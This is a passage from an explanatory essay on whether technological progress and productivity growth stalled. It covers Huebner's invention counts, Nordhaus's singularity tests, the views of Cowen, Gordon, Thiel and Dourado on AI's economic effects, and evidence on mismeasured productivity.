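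Testing also takes much longer in some industries than in others. Brynjolfsson's student could put his app online and let users decide whether it was any good. A company that combines two drugs has to wait to see whether patients recover or fall ill, however many combinations its computers generate. Recombination should therefore speed up software much more than medicine, unless computers can also replace some of the trials.

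## How the slowdown was used against the singularity

Anyone who thinks that progress is accelerating towards a singularity has to explain why measured progress slowed down. Six years before Cowen's book, Huebner (2005), a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre, used a count of inventions to argue that the acceleration had ended long ago. His paper, *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, concluded that the average person's inventiveness peaked in 1873 and that the world had already reached about 85 percent of the technology it would ever find economical.

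### Huebner's count of inventions

Huebner took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published chronology of science and technology and divided the number in each year by world population. He reasoned that if technology had no limit, each invention would give people more to build on, so the average person would become ever more inventive. If it had a limit, inventions per person would follow a bell curve that peaked halfway to the limit.

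He adjusted the bell curve for population growth and fitted it to the figures for 1453 to 2003:

$$r = 15.11\,P^{0.3078}\,\exp\!\left(-0.00001732\,\big[P^{0.3078}(t-1832)\big]^2\right)$$

Here $r$ is the number of important developments a year per billion people, $P$ is world population in billions and $t$ is the year. The curve peaks in 1873, although the decade with the highest rate in the data was the 1840s. Huebner then added up all past and future developments under the curve and called the total the economic limit of technology. By this estimate, the world would reach 90 percent of the limit in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038. In 2024 the rate would fall below the Dark Ages' peak of three developments a year per billion people.

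For comparison, Huebner fitted an exponential curve with no upper limit to the level of technology between 1453 and 1873. The curve grows by 0.7 percent a year and, when extended to 2004, reaches 90 percent of his supposed limit, while the bell curve gives 85 percent. That small difference is a weak basis for rejecting one model and accepting the other.

A falling rate of innovation per person doesn't imply a limit to technology. World population grew by about 1.3 percent a year in the twentieth century. If technology had kept growing by 0.7 percent a year, without limit, the number of developments per person would still have fallen by almost half, which is most of the fall in Huebner's curve. His data suggest that each innovation took more people than before. But Kurzweil's claim was about the total, and Huebner agreed that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth.

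### The replies, and the dates Huebner named

New Scientist asked several futurists for their reactions. In Adler (2005), *Entering a dark age of innovation*, Kurzweil calls the list of events arbitrary and the results therefore meaningless. The list is uneven, with 37 entries for space shuttle missions. Huebner had mentioned those himself and pointed out that removing such minor items would make the recent decline steeper. However, historians may need decades to recognise which recent inventions mattered, which could make the decline look steeper than it was. Kurzweil's objection also applies to his own measure of overall progress, which he does not define.

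Eric Drexler, who developed some of the main ideas behind nanotechnology, preferred to track capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computation. He said some had grown exponentially and others had not, a more careful claim than Kurzweil's. He also expected that, after many years of research, machines that build products atom by atom would take technology well above Huebner's curve.

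John Smart, who ran a think tank on accelerating change and expected a singularity between 2040 and 2080, accepted Huebner's findings but thought they missed progress that happens "under the hood". A modern car, for example, depends on huge amounts of computation that nobody lists as an invention. Huebner answered that if the chroniclers of technology didn't notice something, it was probably minor. This reply is weak because thousands of unnoticed improvements can add up to a large one. Productivity statistics are a better answer to Smart, since a hidden improvement that cuts costs should still raise output per hour.

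Two of Huebner's dates have now passed. Nobody can check his claim that the world would be 90 percent of the way to the limit of technology in 2018, because nobody can observe that limit. His forecast for 2024 is more definite. It puts the rate below three important developments per billion people, which means fewer than about 24 that year in a world of about 8.1 billion. Testing it would require a new chronology compiled by the old standards. Even if the forecast is correct, it is less alarming than it sounds, because Huebner's formula gives only about 22 developments worldwide in 1873, his peak year. He told New Scientist that he was not predicting a return of the Dark Ages.

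Huebner's second set of data, US patents granted to residents divided by the US population, peaked in 1916 and also seemed to trace a bell curve. But *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) shows the rate falling by half by 1985 and recovering to 75 percent of its peak by 1999, and Smart says that newer figures put it at 95 percent. Patent offices can become more lenient, so the recovery doesn't prove that people are inventing more. It does remove the support Huebner claimed from this series, because a bell curve doesn't rise again after its peak. Huebner also qualified his forecast by listing artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the rate again.

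### Thiel at the Singularity Summit

Peter Thiel drew the opposite lesson from slow progress and wanted a singularity sooner. He advised the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which worked on making smarter-than-human AI friendly to people and organised the annual Singularity Summits. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* describes a party at his San Francisco home that opened the second Summit, in September 2007. By the fourth Summit, in New York in October 2009, he had given the institute more than $100,000, according to Forbes (2009).

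Thiel spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit, more than a year before Cowen's book appeared. Khan's *Singularity Summit 2009* gives the title of Thiel's talk as "Macroeconomics and Singularity". Thiel asked the audience which of seven scenarios worried them most. Reason's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?* estimates that 5 percent chose robots that kill everyone, 25 percent a nuclear war starting between Israel and Iran, 30 percent biological terrorism, and 30 percent a singularity that takes too long to happen. Thiel said the last of these was his own greatest worry.

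Thiel's reasoning was financial. The New Atlantis reported from the hall that he described every form of credit as a claim on the future. Many borrowers can meet those claims only if the economy grows. He therefore regarded the 2008 crisis as a technology crisis rather than a housing crisis. Without faster growth, he thought, Americans might have to save 40 percent of their incomes and retire at 80. The reporter asked what would happen if growth eventually reached a limit anyway, and Thiel said people would have to deal with that when it came.

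Thiel could fund the institute and still believe in stagnation, because the stagnation thesis describes the past few decades, while a donation to AI research is a bet on what particular people might do next. If ordinary progress is too slow to pay for promises already made, a technology that could restart it becomes more valuable, even if it is unlikely to work. Thiel could not consistently have accepted both stagnation and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, but he rejected Kurzweil's law. His argument shows only why a singularity would be useful, since needing growth doesn't make it more likely.

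### Nordhaus's two routes to a singularity

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize, tried to work out what an approaching singularity would look like in economic data. He circulated a first draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* in 2015 and published the paper in an economics journal as Nordhaus (2021). The account below follows the revised draft, Nordhaus (2017).

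Nordhaus found that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. He argued that this alone implies nothing about economic growth, because people can't eat electronic output and production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace them.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is roughly the percentage rise in the relative use of something when its relative price falls by 1 percent. Suppose the price of information halves relative to everything else. If $\sigma$ is 1.25, people use about 2.4 times as much information, relative to other things, and the ratio of spending on information to other spending rises by 19 percent. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much and the ratio falls by 29 percent, so information matters less to the economy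 as it gets cheaper.

In the first route Nordhaus considered, consumers move their spending towards the fast-improving industries. The economist William Baumol had argued the reverse, that industries with slow productivity growth, such as the performing arts, take a rising share of spending because their relative prices keep going up. Nordhaus compared price changes with spending changes in 89 categories of US consumption since 1929. On the whole, categories whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share, which slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six information-technology categories gained share as they got cheaper, but without a consistent pattern. Even a consistent shift towards the fast-improving industries could not produce a singularity, because total growth could never exceed growth in the fastest industry.

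The second route, through production, has no such ceiling. In Nordhaus's model, output depends on labour $L$ and on capital $K$ multiplied by its productivity $A$, which improves at a constant rate $h$:

$$Y = F(AK,\,L), \qquad g_Y = \alpha\,(g_A+g_K) + (1-\alpha)\,g_L$$

As in the growth accounting earlier, $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. If $\sigma$ is below 1, that share shrinks towards zero and output eventually grows only as fast as the labour force. If $\sigma$ equals 1, the share stays constant and growth settles at a steady rate. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the share rises towards 100 percent, labour stops limiting production, and output approaches $cAK$, where $c$ is a constant. With a saving rate $s$ and depreciation $\delta$, growth is then

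$$g_Y \approx h + s\,c\,A - \delta$$

Since $A$ keeps growing, the growth rate rises without limit. Machines produce output that funds more machines, and each generation is more productive than the last. In a simulation with a fixed labour force, $h$ at 10 percent a year and $\sigma$ at 1.25, growth looks unremarkable for decades but becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. Wages also rise sharply, although workers' share of income falls towards zero.

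### The six tests

Nordhaus derived six tests from the production model and applied them to US data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and too uncertain to place on either side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
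| Capital's share of income rising | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and almost 0.5 since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital a growing share of all capital | Rising, mainly through intellectual property, though the share of computers fell recently | Positive |
| Productivity growth rising outside information technology | No broad rise | Negative |

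The last test deals with mismeasurement. If computers were improving faster than the statistics showed, the industries that use them should show unexplained productivity gains, but most did not. Futurism puts the score at two of seven tests instead of two of six, but its list includes falling prices for capital goods, which the 2017 draft doesn't count as a test, so Futurism was probably describing another version.

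Nordhaus defined the singularity as the year when economic growth passes 20 percent, which happens in his simulation when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. The share was about 40 percent in 2015. At 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years; he rounds the wait to 100 years in his summary table. At the slower pace since 1990, it would take two centuries. By the same method, information capital would need more than 100 years to become dominant.

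Nordhaus called these projections primitive, and their serious weakness is that they extend a straight line through a process that should speed up according to his own model. The two positive results aren't clear evidence of a singularity either. Some economists attribute much of the rise in capital's share to housing and measurement error, and almost everyone who expects a singularity expects it in less than a century. The published version, whose opening is reprinted in the finance blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), calls the conclusion "tentative" and offers the tests as early warning signs.

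Tests based on gradual trends would give an uncertain amount of warning before a singularity. Nordhaus noted that pilot productivity doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when it needs none. If the last human in a process limits its output, the gains from automation may stay modest until that person is no longer needed. The tests would then detect a slow singularity well in advance, but would detect a sudden one late.

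### Kurzweil's forecast and American GDP

Kurzweil rarely expressed his ideas as growth rates, but he did in the January 2001 version of *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He wrote that the US economy could safely grow faster than 3.5 percent a year, which policymakers then treated as the limit, and that its long-term growth rate would keep rising. He also wrote that recessions would probably be shallow and short.

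*Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, compared this with growth between 2002 and 2024. Annual growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The recession that began in late 2007 was the deepest since the Great Depression. FAI says that Kurzweil left the growth passage out of later reprints of the essay, and that it knows of no growth forecast by him after 2005.

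In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil accepts that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s and calls this a puzzle. He argues that GDP leaves out most of the value of information products. In 1963 MIT paid $3.1 million for a computer he used as a student, and all of it counted as economic activity, whereas a smartphone hundreds of thousands of times more powerful adds a few hundred dollars. He also values the hours Americans spend on social media at the minimum wage or more, and arrives at over $1 trillion a year, compared with $36 billion in recorded advertising revenue.

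Even if the $1 trillion figure is right, it is only a third of the $3 trillion in output that Syverson estimated the slowdown had cost by the mid-2010s. The $1 trillion figure is probably too high, because people who scroll through Facebook would otherwise have spent much of that time on other things they enjoyed, such as television. The explanation also changes Kurzweil's prediction. In 2001 he expected acceleration to appear in GDP, and by 2024 he was explaining why it hadn't. FAI concludes that if the benefits of technology don't appear in GDP, the government can't easily tax them, which is awkward for anyone who hopes AI will pay off the US national debt.

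### When world growth stopped accelerating

The blogger Scott Alexander's 2019 essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* begins with a 1960 paper by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues. They found that world population had been growing at an ever faster rate, and their formula for it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The world economy had accelerated similarly for thousands of years, but population and economic growth both stopped accelerating around 1960.

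Alexander's explanation is a feedback loop. In a world of poor farmers, better technology feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to population $N$, and population is proportional to technology, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = kN$$

which is the rule behind the "rising rate" column in the table of growth patterns earlier. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, so that extra output no longer produced extra people. Huebner's paper dates the peak in world population growth to 1963. Estimates of population and output in ancient times are rough, so the exact shape of the earlier curve is uncertain, but the later slowdown in population growth is not.

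Alexander argued in his essay that growth really had accelerated, and that the acceleration ended for an identifiable reason. He thought AI might restart it, because an economy that can spend money on artificial researchers no longer depends on birth rates.

### "Has not" and "cannot"

There is good evidence that economic growth did not accelerate in the half century to the mid-2010s. US productivity growth fell, capital did not grow relative to output, and GDP missed Kurzweil's only growth forecast. This is strong evidence against his version of accelerating change, in which the acceleration is continuous and had already begun. It is much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because nobody who expects one thinks it should begin before machines can do most research themselves.

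The slowdown alone does not show that growth cannot accelerate. An economist in 1700 who extended the trend of the previous four centuries would have forecast almost no growth in British incomes. That forecast would have been accurate for decades before becoming badly wrong. Nordhaus did not think physics ruled out a singularity either. The first electronic computers used about 55 watts for each operation per second, whereas a desktop machine of the mid-2010s used 75 watts for ten trillion operations per second, so output can grow much faster than energy use.

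A better argument that a singularity cannot happen would have to show that each discovery would take machine researchers more effort than the last, as it does for human ones. The AI researcher François Chollet and the philosopher David Thorstad have both argued along these lines. Their case depends on how quickly research gets harder. GDP figures alone can't measure this because they don't include how much research went into the growth.

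## What the stagnation theorists said about AI, before and after 2022

Cowen, Gordon and Thiel formed their views on stagnation when the best-known AI systems played chess or answered customer-service calls. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request, became a mass product. Gordon has hardly changed his mind since then. Thiel treats AI as the one exception to stagnation. Cowen, the most enthusiastic of the three about AI, has changed his explanation of why growth stays slow.

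### Cowen before 2022

Cowen's 2013 book *Average Is Over*, the sequel to *The Great Stagnation*, is largely about intelligent machines. One of its main examples is freestyle chess, in which teams of people play with the help of chess software. Cowen expected that a highly educated minority who worked well with such machines would become wealthy, while most other people would earn little and live on cheap goods. He drew on Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Race Against the Machine* and on Kurzweil, but rejected Kurzweil's idea that people would physically merge with machines.

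The two books seem to contradict each other, though their forecasts can both be right if they describe different decades. Reviewing the second for Slate, the journalist Matthew Yglesias noted that Cowen blamed slow technology for holding back the median household in the first book, then predicted in the second that fast technology would do so. He thought Cowen's real explanation was policy in both cases. If both forecasts are right, a stagnant median income, on which the first book relied, can't show that innovation is slow.

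Reason's *Is the Great Stagnation Over?* (2021) describes a panel at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, where Cowen and three other economists broadly agreed that the stagnation was ending. AI was a small part of the case. The panellist Michael Strain listed it along with batteries, vaccines and driverless trucks, while Cowen talked more about vaccines and clean energy. Cowen also warned that these two might not do much for American GDP, because a malaria vaccine mostly helps people in poor countries and solar power prevents future climate damage without making anyone feel richer today. He said world growth could stay at about 2.2 percent a year for decades. The usual statistics might therefore miss the recovery he described, which would make it hard to tell whether he was right.

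### Cowen's case for a slow takeoff

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) estimated that AI would raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point, and called the figure "very much a guess". He uses "take-off" to mean how fast AI changes the economy, not how fast the models improve. He is about as optimistic about the models themselves as the people he talks to in the field.

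Cowen starts with the industries that will make the least use of AI. As Baumol described, industries with slow productivity growth tend to take a rising share of the economy. Government and industries that depend on government money already make up much of the US economy, and Cowen expects them to adopt AI late and use it badly. He told someone who worked in AI that they would be convinced if they sat in on a university's faculty senate.

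TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), an unsigned summary of a January 2026 interview, classes roughly half the economy as sluggish, namely government, nonprofits, higher education and health care. If AI does nothing for that half, the other half has to grow only one percentage point faster to add half a point to total growth. That is a small effect for something Cowen compares to Star Trek technology landing in the backyard. If the responsive half grew five points faster, total growth would at first rise by 2.5 points. Spending would then shift towards the slow half, but Nordhaus found that such shifts have reduced US growth by only about 0.1 points a year since 1929. Slow sectors alone therefore can't explain Cowen's low estimate, which also requires AI to have a fairly small effect in the industries that welcome it.

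He expects that because of human bottlenecks. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the FDA still approves drugs at its own pace, so patients don't get ten times as many medicines. Other bottlenecks aren't regulatory, such as a shortage of energy or employees who hate AI. The drug example leaves out that AI could improve the ideas as well as multiply them. Suppose clinical trials can test 100 drugs a year and 10 of them work. If 1,000 drugs are waiting instead of 100, patients still get 10 new medicines a year. But if AI helps companies pick drugs that work twice as often, patients get 20 from the same number of trials.

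Cowen's more extreme version of the argument uses the O-ring model, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In this model, the weakest contributor to some kinds of work determines the quality of the whole. A basketball team's opponents, for instance, can keep shooting over its worst defender. Cowen expects people to become the weakest contributors wherever they work with AI, and therefore expects much of the extra intelligence in each new model to be wasted. This is almost the reverse of his chess example from 2013, in which people who worked well with machines prospered. He makes an exception for calculations that a machine can finish without human help. That exception could become very large if AI can do more of each job alone, since it would then wait for people less often.

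He adds that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, so extra intelligence may not raise output much. The earnings comparison is a poor guide to AI, because AI also differs from a clever employee in speed, price and the number available.

Cowen also makes two historical arguments. Electricity took up to forty years to spread, and although he thinks AI will spread faster, he says new technologies usually take longer than even sophisticated observers expect. He adds that North American growth has seldom been far from 2 percent a year, despite everything that has changed there since 1600, though he admits he can't explain why. A longer record gives this argument less support, since British incomes grew only about a tenth as fast in the four centuries before 1700.

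With an extra half point of annual growth, an economy growing by 2.5 percent instead of 2 would double in 28 years rather than 35, and after 30 years it would be about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Cowen expects the world to be very different by then, though most people would not notice much from one year to the next. An extra 16 percent seems too small to justify "very different", unless he is thinking of benefits that GDP omits. Even if the whole half point came from productivity, it would restore less than half of the 1.1 points that annual US productivity growth lost after 1973.

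Cowen has kept to his estimate. According to a description of his May 2026 talk in New York, reproduced in the blog post *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), human bottlenecks will limit AI to raising growth from about 2 to about 2.5 percent. The talk also covered two new kinds of job, running experiments and gathering data for AI, which both involve collecting facts about the world that a model can't work out by itself. He expected the global poor and people with initiative to gain and elite professionals to lose, whereas in 2013 he had expected highly educated people to gain.

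His diagnosis has changed more than his forecast. In 2011 he thought the economy lacked powerful new technologies. He now thinks it has one in AI but will be slow to absorb it. He expects slow adoption in health care and education, which he described in 2011 as industries that spent more without getting much better.

### Gordon: gradual change, before and after

Gordon's 2016 book treated AI as a source of gradual change. His 2018 paper, *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, gave his reasons in more detail. In it, he looked 25 years ahead and picked four technologies that might raise productivity: 3-D printing, driverless vehicles, robots and AI. He expected their effects to be "gradual and evolutionary, not sudden and revolutionary".

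Some of his evidence came from a game he liked to play in daily life called "find the robot". He had yet to spot one in a shop, restaurant, hotel or hospital. He also cited a 2015 Pentagon robotics contest in which the winning robot took 45 minutes to do chores, such as climbing steps and turning a valve, that would have taken a person ten minutes at most. And he argued that even if a delivery truck could drive itself, someone would still have to carry the parcel to the door.

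He wrote that AI was "nothing new". People encountered it whenever they spoke to a computer on a customer-service line or got a book recommendation from Amazon. It had been replacing workers, including most travel agents, for at least two decades without any sign of a productivity revolution. He also cited a McKinsey survey in which business leaders said that big data and advanced analytics had so far raised revenue or cut costs by less than 1 percent.

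That was a fair account of AI in 2018, but as a forecast it assumed that future AI would affect the economy much as phone menus and book recommendations had. Optimists denied this. A program that can write other programs may have little in common with a phone menu, even though both are called AI.

Gordon also devoted much of the passage to jobs. By his account, the Oxford economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had predicted in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs would disappear within 20 years. He answered that the economy had created 10.1 million jobs in the following four years. That growth is some evidence against mass unemployment, although 16 years of the forecast remained. Employment and productivity can rise together, as they did in the United States in the late 1990s, so job growth isn't evidence against rapid productivity growth.

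Gordon had not revised his forecast by 2025, despite seven more years of progress in AI. "It's not going to be a revolution," he said of AI that year in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*. He expected AI to raise productivity, but not to transform it as electricity and computers had. He compared AI with the smartphones and apps of the previous 20 years, which had brought only modest gains.

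Gordon's reasoning had shifted a little, though. He now doubted that AI could automate a large enough share of work to make much difference to the whole economy. This is a better argument than "nothing new", because it can be correct even if the technology is impressive. If AI saves a third of the labour on a tenth of the country's work, output per hour rises by about 3.4 percent, or a third of a point a year over a decade. If it saves a third of the labour on half of the work, the gain is 20 percent, or about 1.8 points a year. Gordon's conclusion therefore depends on the share staying small, and that share can grow as AI improves.

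### Thiel: from distant question to main hope

Thiel lectured on start-ups at Stanford in 2012 (Wang, *Lecture notes by Peter Thiel*), and one class covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can. A forum post about that class, *Peter Thiel’s AGI discussion in his startups class @ Stanford*, mentions that he had invested in Vicarious, a start-up working on AGI. But in the lectures and in his 2014 book *Zero to One*, he treated AGI as a distant question.

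At another Stanford talk, on legal technology, someone asked him about machines that work like the human brain. The blog post *In Reality The Move Was Caused By A Bug* reprints his answer. He said that anyone who could model the brain perfectly could probably build a machine version, but that this might not be possible. In the short term, he expected more computers like the ones that beat people at chess without thinking like them. Today's language models fit neither description well, because they learn from human writing without modelling the brain and can do far more than play one game.

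Thiel's view of AI has changed a great deal since then, but he still believes in the stagnation thesis. In June 2025 he gave an interview to Ross Douthat of the New York Times. The Nation reported that he still thought the West had entered a long stagnation in the 1970s, and that it would continue without a radical shake-up. Woodhouse, in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, interpreted him as saying that technology had stagnated everywhere except in AI. *EA as Antichrist*, a forum post that tries to explain Thiel's views without judging them, attributes to him the stronger claim that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation.

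He has also become more concerned with the political effects of stagnation. Adevărul's *Occidentul nu moare de prea multă tehnologie. Ci de prea puțin viitor*, a Romanian commentary on his conversation with the German publisher Mathias Döpfner, sets out the argument that when an economy stops growing, one group can gain only at another's expense, so politics becomes a fight over who gets what. On this view, AI could end the fight by restoring growth. The commentary objects that this is a hypothesis, and that migration, social media and distrust of institutions also divide people.

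If AI is the only way out of stagnation, restricting it is very dangerous. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reported that Thiel called Pope Leo XIV, who had asked for rules on AI, an unwitting "Chinese communist agent". Bug's *Thiel*, a Croatian report of the same event, explains that Thiel thought Americans might listen to the pope but the Chinese would not, so only the Americans would slow down. Later that year, he told a private audience in Nashville that regulation was a step towards a "one world government", according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026).

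This fits Thiel's older theory that regulation stifled nuclear power and medicine while computing was spared. But the theory also makes it hard to see how AI could end the stagnation. Thiel already considered computing an exception in 2011, so better software alone would only continue the pattern. AI would also have to improve energy, transport and medicine, and better software wouldn't remove the regulation that, in his theory, holds them back.

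The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* describes a similar problem in research. Thiel says the inputs to science have "gone up a lot", so he doesn't blame a lack of funding. He partly blames the Second World War, when the government expanded science quickly but made it bureaucratic and uniform. If he is right, AI systems that do research within the same institutions might be another large input that produces disappointing results. They would help more if they let scientists work outside those institutions.

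Fortune's *Peter Thiel previously warned AI is a bigger threat to tech roles* (2026) revisited a 2024 conversation in which Thiel told Cowen he thought AI threatened technical jobs more than creative ones. By Thiel's account, talented people had gone into computing because it was one of the few fields still open to them. AI could therefore reduce opportunities in computing before it opened up other fields.

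### Dourado: rules that AI does not change

The economist Eli Dourado argued in 2023 that rules hold back housing, energy, transport and health, and that AI does not change those rules. An architect with good software might design a block of flats in an afternoon, but the builder would still have to wait for a permit.

Dourado and Cowen describe different obstacles, and health care is the only industry on both of their lists. Cowen argues that universities could adopt AI quickly but their staff don't want to. In the industries Dourado describes, such as housing, a builder may be eager to use AI and still be unable to put up more houses. If both men are right, the obstacles affect well over half the economy.

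Dourado's argument is strongest where a rule sets a fixed limit, such as a ban on tall buildings. It is weaker where the rule mainly creates paperwork, because AI could prepare an environmental review or check plans against the building code much more cheaply. But neighbours who oppose a project could also use AI to write longer objections. Governments might eventually loosen some of the rules that now limit AI's benefits, because they would have a stronger reason to allow a new kind of power station or medicine if AI made it much more valuable.

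### What would prove them wrong

Gordon has come closest to accepting a test of his view. He has a bet with Brynjolfsson, which he loses if US productivity growth averages more than 1.8 percent a year in the 2020s. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* gives the terms. Gordon told Marketplace that he would be happy for AI to surprise him. However, productivity growth could exceed 1.8 percent for reasons unrelated to AI, so he could lose the bet and still be right that AI is not a revolution.

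If Cowen's half-point estimate is right, it will be almost impossible to confirm, because growth varies so much from year to year. If growth in a typical year differs from its long-run average by about 2 percentage points, and one year's deviation doesn't affect the next, the uncertainty in an average over $n$ years is about $2/\sqrt{n}$ points. It takes 64 years for this to fall to a quarter of a point, which is small enough to make a half-point effect reasonably clear. If the estimate is far too low, it will be easy to refute, since a jump to growth of 10 percent a year would stand out almost at once.

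Financial markets offer a faster test. In his 2025 essay, Cowen argued that traders knew about AI and that prices still did not reflect expectations of a very rapid transformation. He has since challenged people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that most of the investment advice he had received from such people was optimistic, and that some of it, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, had paid off well. The worriers and the enthusiasts both expect AI to become extremely powerful, so they tend to recommend the same investments.

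Nvidia's share price is a poor guide to economic growth because the company can profit from data centres that never pay for themselves. Interest rates are a better guide. In the textbook formula for the neutral rate, with $\theta$ equal to 1, real interest rates would rise by 8 percentage points if people came to expect consumption to grow by 10 percent a year instead of 2. An increase anywhere near that size with no other obvious cause, such as a surge in government borrowing, would show that investors no longer agreed with Cowen, although they might be wrong.

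Thiel has offered no test of his view. He could say that AI ended the stagnation if it transforms medicine, or blame regulators if it doesn't. The evidence hardest for him to explain would be rapid progress in a heavily regulated industry whose rules had not changed, or continued stagnation in a deregulated one.

Dourado's argument is easier to check, because building permits are much easier to get in some places than in others. If he is right, AI should increase house-building more where permits are easy to get. An equal increase where they are scarce would mean that permits were not the main obstacle.

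## Was the slowdown real or mismeasured?

Cowen and Gordon treat the productivity slowdown as a fact that needs explaining. Brynjolfsson, McAfee, Mokyr and the economist Martin Feldstein have argued that at least part of it is a statistical error, because innovation continued but the official figures did not capture it.

There are good reasons to suspect mismeasurement. GDP counts what people pay for, so it leaves out most of the benefit of free services such as online maps. It can even fall when people become better off, for example when they stop paying for phone calls and use WhatsApp instead.

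Statisticians also have to separate inflation from improvement, because they calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If this year's laptop costs the same as last year's but is twice as good, the index should fall by half. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, found cases where the official indices are hard to believe. After 2010 the index for personal computers fell no faster than their average selling price, which would mean computers had stopped improving. Between 1993 and 2014 the index for storage equipment fell by 12 percent a year, while the price of a gigabyte on a hard disk fell by 35 percent a year.

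New products also enter price indices late. Mobile phones entered the US consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had fallen by around 80 percent.

### When an error can hide a slowdown

All these errors make growth look slower than it is, but they can create a false slowdown only if they get worse when growth appears to slow. The table starts from Syverson's growth rates for 1995–2004 and 2005–2015 and adds hypothetical errors.

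| Growth missed each year, before and after 2004 | True growth before, percent | True growth after, percent | True slowdown, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1 point, then 1 point | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 1 point, then 1.5 points | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 1 point, then 2.5 points | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 1 point, then 0.7 points | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

A constant error, however large, leaves the slowdown intact, and an error that shrinks makes the true slowdown bigger than the published one.

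Measurement errors were certainly large before 2004. In 1996 the Boskin Commission, which reported to the US Senate on the consumer price index, estimated that overlooked improvements in new goods added at least half a percentage point a year to measured inflation. The statistical agencies adopted many of its recommendations before the slowdown began, so the error should have shrunk if nothing else had changed.

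### Correcting the price of computers

Byrne and his co-authors, who worked at the Federal Reserve and the International Monetary Fund, recalculated US growth with better price indices for the whole period. Official figures understated the annual fall in computer prices by 8 percentage points in 1995–2004, and the error grew to 12 points in 2004–14.

By 2014, the United States had largely stopped making computers, and GDP counts only what a country produces itself. Computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9 percent of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5 percent by 2014. As a rough guide, an 8-point error on 2.9 percent of output understates growth by 0.23 points, while a 12-point error on 0.5 percent understates it by 0.06.

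Byrne and colleagues also made more speculative corrections for software, specialised equipment and intangible investment, meaning spending on things like training and design that pays off later. They then adjusted for internet access, online shopping, fracking and globalisation. Globalisation had inflated the earlier figures because, when American firms switched to cheaper foreign suppliers, statisticians missed the saving, undercounted imports and so overcounted domestic output. The corrected rows below are calculated from their business-sector estimates.

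| Labour productivity growth, percent a year | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 | Slowdown, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 3.26 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| After correcting equipment, software and intangibles | 3.75 | 1.62 | 2.13 |
| After the other adjustments as well | 3.68 | 1.73 | 1.95 |

Growth looks better in both periods after correction, but it improves more in the earlier one, so the slowdown gets slightly larger.

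Better price indices do even less to raise measured TFP growth, because computers are an input as well as an output. Suppose investment is 20 percent of output, capital's share of income is a third, and statisticians understate investment growth by 3 percentage points a year. True output growth is then 0.6 points higher than published. In the long run the capital stock also grows 3 points faster than published, which accounts for 1 point of output growth, so true TFP growth is 0.4 points lower than published.

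These estimates are least certain for software and specialised equipment, which made up 68 percent of investment in information technology by 2014, because there is little direct evidence on their prices. To see how much this might matter, the economists assumed that true software prices had fallen 5 percent a year faster than their index showed after 2004, but not before. This raised estimated productivity growth after 2004 by only about 0.1 percentage points.

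The slowdown also reached industries whose output is comparatively easy to measure. TFP growth fell in about two thirds of industries, and it fell especially sharply in wholesale and retail trade and in manufacturing outside information technology. A shift of spending towards badly measured services doesn't explain the slowdown either, because TFP growth is almost the same when each industry's weight is held at its 1987 level.

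### Looking for $2.7 trillion

Syverson started by asking how much output statisticians would have to be missing for mismeasurement to explain the slowdown. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2017) describes four tests of that explanation. The figures here come from Syverson's 2016 working paper.

Productivity across the whole economy grew about 0.32 percentage points a quarter more slowly after 2004 than in the preceding decade. Over 43 quarters, that difference compounds to 15 percent of GDP, or $2.7 trillion a year by late 2015. If mismeasurement explains the whole slowdown, the average American was by then receiving $8,400 a year in unrecorded benefits that had not existed in 2004.

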